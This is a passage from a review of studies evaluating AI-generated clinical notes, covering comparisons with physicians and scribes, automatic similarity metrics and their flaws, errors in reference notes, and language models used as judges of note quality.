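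### One-line summaries in the emergency department

Golchini and colleagues studied the opening sentence of an emergency physician's note, which gives the patient's age, relevant history and reason for coming. GPT-4o wrote this sentence using the notes from the patient's last hospital admission and the complaint recorded on arrival. For 99 visits, 21 emergency physicians in San Francisco compared GPT-4o's sentence with the treating physician's.

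GPT-4o scored higher for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40 out of 5), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and clinical usefulness (3.88 against 3.21). The raters' preferences were much closer. They chose GPT-4o's sentence 50 times and the physician's 38 times, with 11 ties. Leaving out the ties, they preferred GPT-4o's sentence in 56.8% of comparisons, with a confidence interval of 46.4% to 66.7%, which is compatible with an even split. The raters' comments suggest that preferences were closer because some raters preferred a physician's sentence that included the one piece of history that would change their approach, such as earlier drug-resistant bacteria in the urine of a patient with abdominal pain.

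The design favored GPT-4o on accuracy because raters had the same old notes as the model, while the treating physician wrote after seeing the patient. One rater rejected a physician's sentence with the comment "She's not actually on oxygen which is why I don't like A." The rater was relying on notes from an earlier stay, and the patient could have been on oxygen when she arrived this time. Golchini and colleagues excluded 12 visits where the two sentences gave different complaints, but they acknowledge that some of the imbalance remains and that GPT-4o's measured advantage is probably an upper limit.

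Only one physician rated each visit, so the team couldn't measure agreement between raters. In its statistical model, the raters differed in strictness by about 0.65 to 0.80 points, as much as the gap in accuracy between GPT-4o and the physicians. These differences largely don't affect the comparison, because the same physician scored both sentences for each visit, but disagreement over which facts belong in the sentence could still affect it.

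Hartman and colleagues had found the opposite with longer emergency handoff notes. The physicians' notes scored higher on every criterion, including readability (4.64 against 4.00) and selection of relevant information (4.76 against 4.24). The difference could be due to their older model, Llama 2, as well as the task.

### AI scribes working from recordings

Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration tested 11 AI scribes on recordings of five simulated primary care visits. The visits covered low back pain, chest pain, newly diagnosed diabetes, a pharmacy consultation and a nurse's follow-up of heart failure. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 18 physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers also wrote notes from the recordings, and that 30 raters scored the AI and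 human notes on the ten-item version of the PDQI-9. NEJM Clinician reports that each visit had three human notes and six raters.

The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five visits. The widest gap, 43.8 against 20.3 out of 50, was in the low back pain visit, whose recording had a lot of background noise. Federal Practitioner reports that another visit had speech through a medical mask and two had accented speech, and that the gaps were wider where there was noise or a mask. These difficulties can't fully explain the clinicians' higher scores, because their notes also scored higher in at least one visit that had none of them.

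The scribes also scored lower on each of the ten items, and the gaps were especially large in thoroughness, organization and usefulness. The team's contracts prevented it from interpreting results for individual products, so the average over 11 products could hide a few that wrote notes as good as the clinicians', or some that failed badly.

Foo and colleagues found a more favorable result in Australia with four commercial scribes. Two general practitioners each saw two simulated patients and typed their own notes while the scribes listened. The doctors' notes averaged 38 out of 50, and the four scribes averaged 40, 44, 44 and 45. The overall difference was not significant (P = 0.071).

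The doctors came last largely because of one of the three raters, who gave their notes an average of 27 and the scribes' notes 32 to 44. The other two raters each scored the doctors level with the lowest-scoring scribe. Scores for accuracy, thoroughness, succinctness and freedom from hallucination differed significantly, but the differences found in follow-up tests all involved one product, which had the highest average. The results therefore don't show that scribes in general beat doctors on these qualities.

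In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Erin Palm and colleagues studied Suki's AI scribe using recordings of 97 real outpatient visits in five specialties, taken from the company's database for October 2024. For each specialty, one physician who had not been at the visits wrote reference notes from the audio and transcripts. Two clinicians then rated the reference note and the scribe's note for each visit.

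| Measure | Suki's scribe | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all items (1 to 5) | 4.20 | 4.25 |
| Accurate | 3.98 | 4.13 |
| Thorough | 4.22 | 3.80 |
| Organized | 4.19 | 4.01 |
| Succinct | 3.72 | 4.40 |
| Internally consistent | 4.31 | 4.47 |
| Hallucination flagged | 31% | 20% |
| Preferred overall | 47% | 39% |

The physicians' notes had a slightly higher average score, but the raters more often preferred the scribe's. The average gives succinctness and thoroughness equal weight, and the raters may have cared more about thoroughness. Their preferences may also have depended on the individual physician. In obstetrics and gynecology, the two raters preferred the physician's notes in 88% and 65% of visits, while in cardiology the figures were 15% and 35%. Because each specialty had only one physician, the effect of the specialty's difficulty can't be separated from that of the physician's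 skill.

The 20% figure for physicians is striking because they had never met the patients. In the discharge summaries, an apparent hallucination could be something the doctor knew from the ward. Here the writers had only the recording, the transcript and limited information about the patient and clinician, so the flagged statements were more likely to be mistakes or clinical inferences. The general practitioners' notes in Foo's study left both possibilities open. One doctor recorded a high body mass index when the conversation had mentioned only the patient's weight, but the doctor could have judged this by looking at the patient.

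Average agreement between Suki's raters ranged from 0.68 in cardiology to 0.88 in orthopedics on the r<sub>WG</sub> index, a lenient measure. The lowest value was 0.48, for organization in cardiology, and the team traced some of the disagreement to one rater who consistently gave lower scores. Palm and colleagues described the PDQI-9 as a "validated, practical framework" for evaluating such notes, but within a year Suki was arguing that the scale was unsuitable for that purpose.

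### Why the results conflict

The comparisons differed in what the model worked from, how the clinician wrote, and who ran the study:

| Comparison | Model's source | How the clinician wrote | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Notes from the hospital stay | In routine care | No significant difference |
| Mehri and colleagues | Patient's record | In routine care | Equal total scores, but physicians more trusted |
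| Golchini and colleagues | Notes from an earlier stay | In routine care, after seeing the patient | Model scored higher |
| Reddy and colleagues | Recordings, some with noise, masks or accents | From the recordings | Clinicians scored higher |
| Foo and colleagues | Live simulated visits | While seeing the patient | Scribes scored higher, not significantly |
| Palm and colleagues | Recordings of real visits | From recordings and transcripts | Physicians scored 0.05 points higher |

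Sound quality probably explains some of the conflicting results in the scribe studies. Foo and colleagues gave each product its own laptop and external microphone, and Palm and colleagues discarded recordings too poor to transcribe, but Reddy's team deliberately included difficult audio. A clinician who hears half a sentence through noise can often work out the rest, while a language model may receive a transcript in which the sentence is missing or wrong.

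In Foo's study, the doctors had examined the patients themselves, so findings they didn't say aloud could have put the products at a disadvantage, yet the products did well. Such findings can't explain the gap in Reddy's study, because the clinicians there also had only the recordings.

The task affects whether the model or the clinician writes the more complete note. In both discharge studies, the model's summaries were shorter and less complete than the physicians'. Suki's scribe, however, wrote more thorough but wordier notes than clinicians did. To write a discharge summary, the model must discard most of a long record, whereas a visit note can keep nearly everything of medical interest from one conversation.

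Prompts also affect how much a note leaves out. The vendor's prompt in Groningen told GPT-4o to leave out routine and non-critical details, and Williams and colleagues think a different prompt could have reduced GPT-4 Turbo's omissions but made its notes less concise. A finding that a model's notes are less complete therefore partly reflects the length requested. In the emergency study, the prompt also affected accuracy. Without examples, GPT-4o often presented old events as part of the current visit. Golchini and colleagues reduced these errors by adding to the prompt three sentences that physicians had written for similar patients.

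The human notes were harder to beat in some studies than in others. Foo's doctors, the only ones who wrote while talking to a patient, had the lowest average score of any source in their comparison. In an outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a scribe also scored higher than current clinician practice, at 37.06 against 34.6 out of 40, though this comparison used only 18 pairs of notes. The scribe's advantage came mainly from thoroughness and organization, and the clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate. Reddy's clinicians, who could concentrate on the recording, did much better against the software.

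Professional human scribes would be another reasonable standard, and Reddy's team acknowledged that scribes might have written even better notes than its clinicians did. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of Abridge's AI scribe with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. Note quality was similar for adults, but the AI-assisted notes were worse for children. Physicians also added more text of their own when they used the AI scribe, so the finished notes were partly their work.

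The results don't consistently match the studies' commercial ties. Two of Foo's five authors advise Lyrebird Health, an AI scribe company, and their results favored the scribes. But the study of Suki's own product reported that the product hallucinated more often than physicians did. The Veterans Health Administration is a potential buyer of scribes and had no product to promote, though its choice of difficult recordings made its test harder than the other two tests. Epic supplied the tool in Groningen but had no role in the study's design or analysis.

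The age of the models limits all of these comparisons. The chatbot studies used versions of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded, and Suki's notes date from October 2024. A hospital choosing a model now would need to repeat the comparison with that model, the hospital's own prompt and notes that its clinicians wrote under normal conditions.

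## Automatic scores against a reference note

Checking notes by hand is slow. For *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five clinicians each spent about 30 hours assessing notes on 57 short consultations. A developer who wants to compare ten prompts can't repeat that ten times, so many teams instead use software that calculates how similar a generated note is to a reference note. Moramarco and colleagues found 18 earlier studies of note generation, 13 of which used scores of this kind.

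### How the main scores work

ROUGE counts the words that two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. Precision and recall here count matching words instead of facts. Precision is the share of the generated note's words that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that match the generated note. Papers usually report F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Some scale it from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100.

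Suppose the reference reads "Patient has no chest pain" and a chatbot writes "Patient has chest pain". All four of the chatbot's words are in the reference, so precision is 4/4. The reference has five words and the chatbot's sentence contains four of them, so recall is 4/5. ROUGE-1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.8 / 1.8, or 0.89, for a sentence with the opposite meaning. A correct paraphrase does much worse:

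| Generated sentence | Meaning | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Patient has chest pain" | Opposite | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| "Denies chest pain" | Same | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

In a full note the error almost disappears. If a 490-word note matches its reference except for one missing "no", ROUGE-1 is 0.999.

BERTScore allows for paraphrase. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, so words with similar uses get similar lists. The software pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. "Denies" can get partial credit for matching "no". But in the opposite sentence above, four of the reference's five words still have near-perfect matches, so the average stays high even though the fifth does not. Swapping "left" for "right" also lowers the score only slightly, because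 the two words appear in similar sentences.

*ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) introduced MEDCON, which compares only the medical concepts in the generated and reference notes. Software looks up each note's terms in a large medical catalogue, the Unified Medical Language System, and lists the drugs, disorders, body parts and other concepts it finds. MEDCON is the F1 score for the overlap between the two lists. It doesn't record whether a note affirms or denies a concept, so "chest pain" and "no chest pain" match perfectly.

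BERTScore values are also hard to interpret. In *PriMock57*, Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues (2022) made fake notes from 15 random sentences of each transcript. These scored 0.78, while the best model they tested scored 0.81. Some versions of BERTScore stretch the scale to correct for this narrow range, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare. In *Are LLMs reliable?*, Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025) ranked their own models' scores of 80 to 88 above another team's 60.8 on the same collection of visits. The gap may reflect different versions of BERTScore more than better notes. Many versions also can't process more than 512 word pieces at once, so Yim and colleagues scored one section of a note at a time.

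### The public test sets

Privacy rules make real consultations hard to share, so most published scores come from a few sets of simulated ones:

| Test set | Who spoke | Size | Who wrote the reference notes | Average length of conversation and note, in word pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI-Bench | In 112 visits, a doctor and a volunteer; medical experts composed the other 95 | 207 visits | Software drafted them, and scribes or physicians checked and rewrote them | 1,302 and 490 |
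| PriMock57 | Seven clinicians and 57 actors | 57 visits | The clinician who held the consultation | 1,489 and 161 |
| MTS-Dialog | Nobody; its creators composed each conversation from a section of a clinical note | 1,701 short exchanges | The note sections came first | 142 and 48 |

The conversations in ACI-Bench and PriMock57 are about equally long, but the ACI-Bench notes are three times as long as the PriMock57 notes. A chatbot that always wrote 300-word notes would lose recall on ACI-Bench and precision on PriMock57, whatever their quality.

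ACI-Bench began as material for marketing demonstrations. In 55 of its visits the doctor gives spoken commands to a virtual assistant, and in 40 the doctor dictates to a scribe before or after seeing the patient. The other 112 are plain conversations. To make the demonstrations realistic, the original notes included invented details, such as blood pressure readings that nobody had mentioned. Annotators marked these details, and the team removed most of them.

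### Good scores for unusable notes

The full-note task in MEDIQA-Chat 2023, a competition with 17 teams, took its visits from ACI-Bench (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2023, *Overview of the MEDIQA-Chat 2023 Shared Tasks*). *WangLab at MEDIQA-Chat 2023* (Giorgi, Toma and colleagues, 2023) describes one team's two entries. The entry that came first was GPT-4 with a few example notes in its prompt, and the other was a smaller model trained on the competition's data. Experts preferred GPT-4's notes about as often as notes written by people. In 2023 this was good evidence that a general-purpose model could match purpose-built ones at writing notes.

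The ranking needs more careful interpretation because some useless texts also score well on ACI-Bench. Yim and colleagues tried submitting either the whole transcript as the note or another patient's note, taken from the most similar visit among 67 training examples.

| Text submitted as the note | ROUGE-1, whole note | MEDCON, whole note | BERTScore, Subjective part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's note, with no examples in the prompt | 51.8 | 57.8 | 63.3 |
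| Note by BART, a small model trained on ACI-Bench | 53.5 | 48.2 | 72.4 |
| Another patient's note | 43.9 | 33.3 | 72.1 |
| The transcript | 32.8 | 55.7 | Not reported |

On BERTScore, the Subjective section from the wrong patient's note scored almost nine points higher than GPT-4's. MEDCON avoided this error, but it scored the raw transcript only two points below GPT-4's note. A transcript mentions most of the right medical concepts, but doctors would not want to file it as a note.

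Yim and colleagues give a similar explanation for BART's lead on ROUGE, which they attribute to training that taught the model the dataset's section headings and stock phrases for normal examinations. GPT-4 had no examples to copy in this test, but it did in the competition, so some of its success there may also have come from learning the dataset's style.

### Do the scores track clinicians' judgment?

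Moramarco and colleagues tested 18 automatic scores on PriMock57. Five general practitioners listened to each consultation and corrected five notes on it. The doctor who held the consultation wrote one note, and language models from a generation before ChatGPT wrote the other four. The team timed every correction. If a score measures quality, notes with high scores should take less time to correct.

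Each score needs a reference, and the team tried three. The figures below are rank correlations with editing time, where 1 means the score ranked the notes perfectly by editing time and 0 means it did not help rank them.

| Score | Consulting doctor's note as reference | Reviewer's own jottings as reference | Corrected version of the same note as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
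| ROUGE-L | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Overlap of medical concepts | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

Most studies use a reference like the one in the first column. The team calculated that counting a note's sentences gives a correlation of 0.41, which is better than the result for any version of ROUGE with that reference. The crudest metric, Levenshtein distance, scored best in all three columns. It counts the characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and uses no knowledge of language or medicine.

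Even the first column may be too favorable. The consulting doctor's note was both the reference and one of the five notes tested, so it matched itself perfectly, and it was also quicker to correct than the models' notes.

The last column looks much better, but it is partly circular. The corrected note started as the generated note, so the score and the editing time both reflect how much the reviewer changed. The score also can't replace the clinician, since the reference doesn't exist until the clinician has finished editing.

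The reviewers' rankings by editing time agreed only moderately with each other (Krippendorff's alpha 0.54), so no score could predict them all perfectly.

The scores may be even less informative for better models. Van Veen and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.2 between automatic scores and physicians' ratings of GPT-4's short summaries. The scores measure similarity to a human expert's summary, so a summary that differs from the expert's gets a lower score even when physicians prefer it. The researchers therefore had to compare each score with the size of a physician's preference and ignore its direction.

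### Does reasoning make notes worse?

Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before they answer. *When Reasoning Hurts* (Faisal, 2026) tested whether this helps with SOAP notes. GPT-5.4 and two models with openly available weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote notes on 326 dialogues: 250 synthetic ones from the OMI Health collection, 66 from ACI-Bench and ten from PriMock57.

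Every model wrote notes under four conditions, with reasoning on or off and with or without one retrieved example. The example was a similar dialogue from the same collection with its reference note, and the prompt included an instruction to copy only the example's style. Faisal averaged seven scores for each note: three versions of ROUGE, two other measures of shared wording, and two versions of BERTScore. The composite below gives the three collections equal weight.

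| Model | Neither | Example only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.454 | 0.484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.498 | 0.517 | 0.494 | 0.506 |

Reasoning took GPT-5.4 from first place to last. Faisal concludes that reasoning doesn't reliably improve SOAP notes and "can substantially harm" them.

The first half of that conclusion is fairly well supported, since reasoning raised none of the composite scores. The evidence of harm comes almost entirely from one model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only 0.006 and Gemma-4-E4B only 0.004 without an example, and both models' confidence intervals with and without reasoning overlap heavily.

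The ten PriMock57 dialogues also account for nearly half of GPT-5.4's average drop of 0.061. The drop was 0.033 on OMI Health, 0.063 on ACI-Bench and 0.088 on PriMock57, and the average counts the three collections equally. If every dialogue counted equally, the drop would be about 0.041. Weighting the collections equally is a reasonable way to keep the synthetic dialogues from dominating the average, but it gives each PriMock57 note 25 times the influence of an OMI Health note.

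Something probably went wrong with some of GPT-5.4's notes. With reasoning on, the confidence interval for its composite became about four times as wide, going from 0.507–0.524 to 0.419–0.490. This suggests that some notes failed badly while others were fine, because a slight decline in every note would have moved the interval without widening it much. For example, the model may have made a few notes very short by filling whole sections with "No information provided", as the prompt told it to do when the dialogue didn't support any content. Faisal doesn't report note lengths or separate results for each section, so this is a guess. A developer could fix an occasional failure of this kind without turning reasoning off.

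Two language models that Faisal used as judges also gave GPT-5.4's notes lower scores with reasoning on, by 0.8 and 1.1 points on a five-point scale. Differences in wording alone are unlikely to explain drops that large. But Faisal acknowledges that the judges may also have rewarded similarity to the reference note, which they saw along with the dialogue. The judges disagreed about the other two models, and one gave slightly higher scores with reasoning on. No clinician rated any of the notes.

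When the models ran without reasoning, adding the retrieved example raised the composite for all three by 0.012 to 0.019, but one of the judges gave all three slightly lower marks with the example than without it. Seeing a reference note from the same collection seems to help a model imitate the house style, which raises the composite even if the model's own note is no more useful.

### Errors in the reference notes

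All of these scores treat the reference note as correct. Fox and colleagues tested that assumption because they needed reliable notes to build a benchmark of omissions, and they found a material discrepancy in each of the 98 reference notes they audited. The language model that checked the notes was instructed not to penalize valid paraphrases, and it counted a discrepancy as material if it could change how someone understood or managed the patient.

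| Material discrepancy | PriMock57, 53 notes | ACI-Bench, 45 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 310 | 185 |
| Wrong fact | 139 | 57 |
| Statement without support in the transcript | 60 | 42 |
| Uncertain statement made definite | 57 | 36 |
| Total | 566 | 320 |
| Average per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |

In one visit the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the reference note recorded a contusion as a definite diagnosis.

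These counts depend on a strict standard and a single model. The model then repaired the notes, averaging 19 edits per PriMock57 note and 16 per ACI-Bench note, but 17 of the 98 still failed the final check. Doctors keep PriMock57-style notes short on purpose, so some of the omissions are deberate. In ACI-Bench, Yim and colleagues knowingly kept some details that the conversation didn't support, such as a patient's age or the "type II" after "diabetes", because removing them would have spoiled the notes.

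But clinicians have found errors in the same notes. Moramarco's five reviewers corrected the consulting doctors' PriMock57 notes without knowing that doctors had written them, and found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions per note. A senior clinician re-examined two of those notes. In one, the doctor had written that the patient's wife and children were all vomiting, when only one child had been. In the other, the supposed errors were all reasonable inferences. The true number of errors is therefore uncertain, but the reference notes clearly can't be assumed to be correct.

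An error in the reference note can make a worse note score higher than a better one. The invented pneumonia visit described earlier had ten data elements, including a penicillin allergy. Suppose the reference note omits the allergy but records the other nine correctly. A chatbot's note with all ten then has a precision of 9/10 and a recall of 9/9, for an F1 of 0.95. A note that omits the allergy but has the other nine gets an F1 of 1.0. Similarly, if the reference had the wrong dose of doxycycline, a note that repeated the mistake would score higher than one with the right dose.

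Some of the error from flawed references cancels out when two models are scored against the same ones, because a random slip usually lowers both scores by about the same amount. Consistent habits in the references can still skew the comparison. The PriMock57 references leave out a lot, so a thorough model loses precision on visit after visit. The habit of making uncertain statements definite particularly affects Faisal's study, where the prompt told models not to infer anything and to preserve uncertainty, while some of the references did the opposite. A model that followed the prompt more carefully would match those references less closely, and reasoning could conceivably have that effect. Testing this would require checking GPT-5.4's notes against the transcripts.

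A small difference in score between good models is therefore weak evidence that one is better. When prompted without reasoning or an example, the three models in Faisal's study scored within 0.017 of each other, and the size and direction of any bias from the reference notes are unknown.

### Where automatic scores still help

Automatic scores are inexpensive to run, and the same software always gives the same pair of texts the same score. This makes them useful for detecting sudden failures. If a developer changes a prompt and ROUGE falls sharply on a fixed set of visits, someone should read the notes. GPT-5.4's drop is a useful warning of this kind, although it doesn't show the cause. Someone should also read the notes after a sharp rise, because the new prompt may only have copied the references' headings.

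Published scores would be easier to interpret if researchers always included the scores for a pasted transcript and for another patient's note, as Yim and colleagues did. If a model's score is barely higher than either of these, it provides very little evidence that the model writes good notes.

Using the source itself as the reference removes some weaknesses of automatic scores. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had small language models rewrite real hospital notes. Another model, Gemini 2.5, then split a sample of the originals and rewrites into single facts and checked them against each other. For long notes rewritten by Llama 3.1, the originals supported 90% of the facts in the rewrites (precision 0.90), but the rewrites kept only 31% of the facts in the originals (recall 0.31). A single similarity score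 would not have shown these two results separately. The method still relies on a language model to judge each fact, and the team used it only on a small sample because of the cost.

Similarity scores also work well when the aim is to measure how similar two texts are. Carandang and colleagues used BERTScore to compare notes from repeated runs of one prompt. A hospital could use Levenshtein distance to measure how much clinicians change a draft before they sign it. Neither use requires either text to be correct.

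## Language models as judges of notes

ROUGE and similar scores need a reference note and can penalize a correct paraphrase. A language model used as a "judge" can compare the generated note with the source, without a reference note, and report the errors it finds. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes rapid growth in medical studies of such judges over two years.

The main attraction of using language models as judges is their low cost. In a study at Stanford, 25 clinicians spent a combined 1,618 hours checking statements from summaries of 100 hospital stays. The judges that Fox and colleagues tested in 2026 cost between $0.004 and $0.45 per note. A hospital could run one on every note it produces, which would take its doctors too much time.

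A judge can score the whole note, check each claim in it against the source, or mark it against criteria that physicians wrote for the case.

### Scoring the whole note

In the simplest setup, a language model receives the source, the note and a rating scale, and returns a score with a short explanation. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) reports that Brake and colleagues used models such as Llama 2 this way to assess the consistency of clinical notes, and found agreement comparable to that of human annotators.

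Language models can judge notes on the same scales that clinicians use. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford and colleagues had language models apply the PDSQI-9, which *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced for human raters.

Individual clinicians who used this scale often disagreed, so a language model that agrees with them as well as they agree with each other has met only a modest standard. A model's scores will usually agree better with a panel's average than with any one doctor's scores, so readers need to know which comparison a study made.

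A single score can also be too coarse to pick out flawed notes. In one test by Fox and colleagues, a judge scoring from 0 to 10 gave 198 notes only four different scores, even though its prompt included a list of facts to look for.

### Splitting the note into claims

The Stanford team, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a system that checks a hospital summary one claim at a time:

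1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrites the summary as short statements that each make one claim, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock."
2. The system breaks up the notes in the patient's record in the same way and stores the resulting facts in a database.
3. For each claim, it retrieves the facts that are closest in meaning or wording, and another model ranks them by relevance.
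4. Llama reads the claim alongside the most relevant facts, including when each was recorded and in what type of note. It labels the claim Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed, and gives a reason.

In the paper's example, VeriFact checked a summary for a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct and labeled 27 of 30 claims Supported. It rejected the claim about septic shock because, according to nursing notes, staff had intubated him for a procedure, a reason specific enough for a clinician to check quickly.

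The labels were less consistent for facts the system couldn't find. The retrieved text mentioned neither the patient's cardiomyopathy (a disease of the heart muscle) nor his vomiting, yet VeriFact labeled the cardiomyopathy Not Supported and the vomiting Not Addressed. The search could also have missed evidence that either claim was correct.

To test VeriFact, Chung and colleagues took 13,290 statements from summaries written by physicians and by Llama. Three clinicians labeled each statement, spending about two and a half minutes per verdict. They agreed with each other on up to 88.5% of statements, depending on who wrote the summary and how the team had split it into statements. The final human verdict came from a majority vote and a further review, and VeriFact agreed with it on up to 92.7% of statements. The team takes this to suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician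 at fact-checking.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable. Two clinicians can disagree because either one is wrong, but a disagreement with the final verdict is mostly due to errors by the one party being checked. If each clinician were right 94% of the time and made mistakes independently, then with two possible verdicts a pair would agree on 0.94² + 0.06², or about 89% of statements. That is close to the observed 88.5%, so the typical clinician may have been right about 94% of the time. On this evidence, VeriFact looks roughly as good as a clinician, but not better.

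Clinicians also agreed far less about errors than about correct statements. Among single claims from Llama's summaries that at least one clinician had labeled Not Supported, agreement was 34%. When one of three clinicians dissents, only one of the three pairs agrees (33%), so the clinicians probably seldom all rejected the same claim. The high overall agreement comes mostly from claims that nobody disputed. If VeriFact's verdicts on the sample summary are correct, a judge that approved every claim would have missed every error and still been right about 90% of the claims.

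Physician-written summaries were harder to check. About a fifth of their sentences were fragments, instructions or questions that could not be true or false. The physicians had also talked to the patient and read notes missing from the database, which came from other wards, so a claim labeled Not Addressed might still be true.

VeriFact checks claims only for faithfulness, so it doesn't penalize Llama's summaries for being much shorter than the physicians' (a median of 164 words against 334).

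### Criteria written by physicians

Criteria written for a specific case can cover missing facts as well as wrong ones. OpenAI used this approach in HealthBench Professional, which it released in April 2026. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the test as 525 conversations between a clinician and a model, in which the model under test writes the next reply. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of OpenAI's paper, 142 of the 525 cases involve writing and documentation, including notes, summaries, billing codes and messages to patients.

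A physician wrote each conversation and its criteria, and other physicians reviewed them. GPT-5.4 judges whether a reply meets each criterion. A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for unsafe or harmful content. The score is the points earned as a percentage of the maximum.

Criteria for the invented pneumonia visit might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | First chatbot note |
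|---|---|---|
| Records the penicillin allergy | +10 | Not met |
| Gives the drug and dose | +8 | Met |
| Places the crackles in the right lung | +6 | Not met |
| Records the planned chest X-ray | +6 | Met |
| Includes a fact that nobody mentioned | −5 | Met |

The note earns 8 + 6 − 5 = 9 of 30 points, or 30%. Adding the allergy would raise the score to 63%, but simple recall only from 80% to 90%. Physicians can use the weights to count the allergy as more important than breathlessness on the stairs.

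OpenAI also deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so that models can't raise their scores by including everything. A 4,000-character note loses about six points, even if the case justifies that length.

The Decoder and OpenMFM report these scores for GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, GPT-5.4 alone, and physicians who had unlimited time and web access but no AI:

| Task | ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 alone | Physicians |
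|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical consultations | 51.0 | About 51 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 59.0 | 48.1 | 43.7 |

Writing tasks account for about eight of the 11 points by which ChatGPT for Clinicians beat GPT-5.4 alone. Both use the same model, so the gain must come from the product's instructions, tools or settings. The Decoder points out that it is unclear how much of the difference reflects better clinical work and how much reflects the way OpenAI built the test. GPT-5.4 alone scored only 2.5 points higher than physicians on writing.

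The physicians' score of 32.1 reflects how well their responses met criteria written by other physicians, not how much of what they wrote was correct. Savkov and colleagues found that even two clinicians' checklists for the same consultation can differ considerably. The cases were also unusually difficult. About a third came from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

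OpenAI built the test and selected cases that were hard for its own models, which may make them look worse than competitors that struggle with different cases. But GPT-5.4 graded its own replies, which could have favored it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, and Grok 4.2 scored 36.1.

These scores date from April 2026. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, which is free to all users, performed about as well as the company's latest frontier models on a group of health tests that included HealthBench Professional. In September, OpenAI revised the HealthBench results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because it had configured the earlier evaluation incorrectly.

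Scores can also change with the judge. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B on 29,511 judgments from the original HealthBench. Gemma agreed with individual physicians slightly better than the physicians agreed with each other (F1 scores of 0.698 and 0.672), but it was more lenient than OpenAI's judge, GPT-4.1, on criteria specific to one case. The paper therefore compared models only when the same judge had graded them.

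Physicians have to write these criteria for each case, so a hospital can use them to choose a model but not to check each day's notes. The 25 general questions that Zhou and colleagues derived from clinicians' feedback don't have to be rewritten for each case, but they can't cover details specific to one patient. A model could instead write a new checklist from each transcript. Fox and colleagues included this approach in their study of omissions.

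### A test with 500 planted errors

Recent models seem much better at avoiding false statements than at giving complete answers. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests how well models reason over long medical records of the kind used in insurance cases. GPT-6.2 Sol had the highest accuracy score, 98.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest completeness score, 64.8%. The task isn't note-writing, but if models show a similar imbalance when they write notes, it would be especially important for judges to catch omissions.

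To test this, Fox and colleagues created notes with a known gap from 117 consultations, including visits from PriMock57 and ACI-Bench and others they had written themselves. A language model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing the note, and other models checked the list. The team corrected the reference note to match the list, then made a copy with one error.

This produced 500 pairs of notes. The flawed note omitted a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered one in 202. Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed the models' checks. The team also made pairs in which part of the fact, or a second mention of it, remained in the note.

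Eight simple judges, using a GPT model with reasoning turned off, scored 495 of the pairs. Each judge scored the flawed note and the clean one separately. For each pair, it earned one point if it gave the flawed note the lower score and half a point for a tie, so guessing would average 0.5.

| What the judge looked for | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered facts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
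| Unsupported statements | Yes or no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Unsupported statements | Yes or no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Unsupported statements | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Unsupported statements | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Unsupported statements and missing facts | Yes or no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Unsupported statements and missing facts | Yes or no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Unsupported statements and missing facts | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
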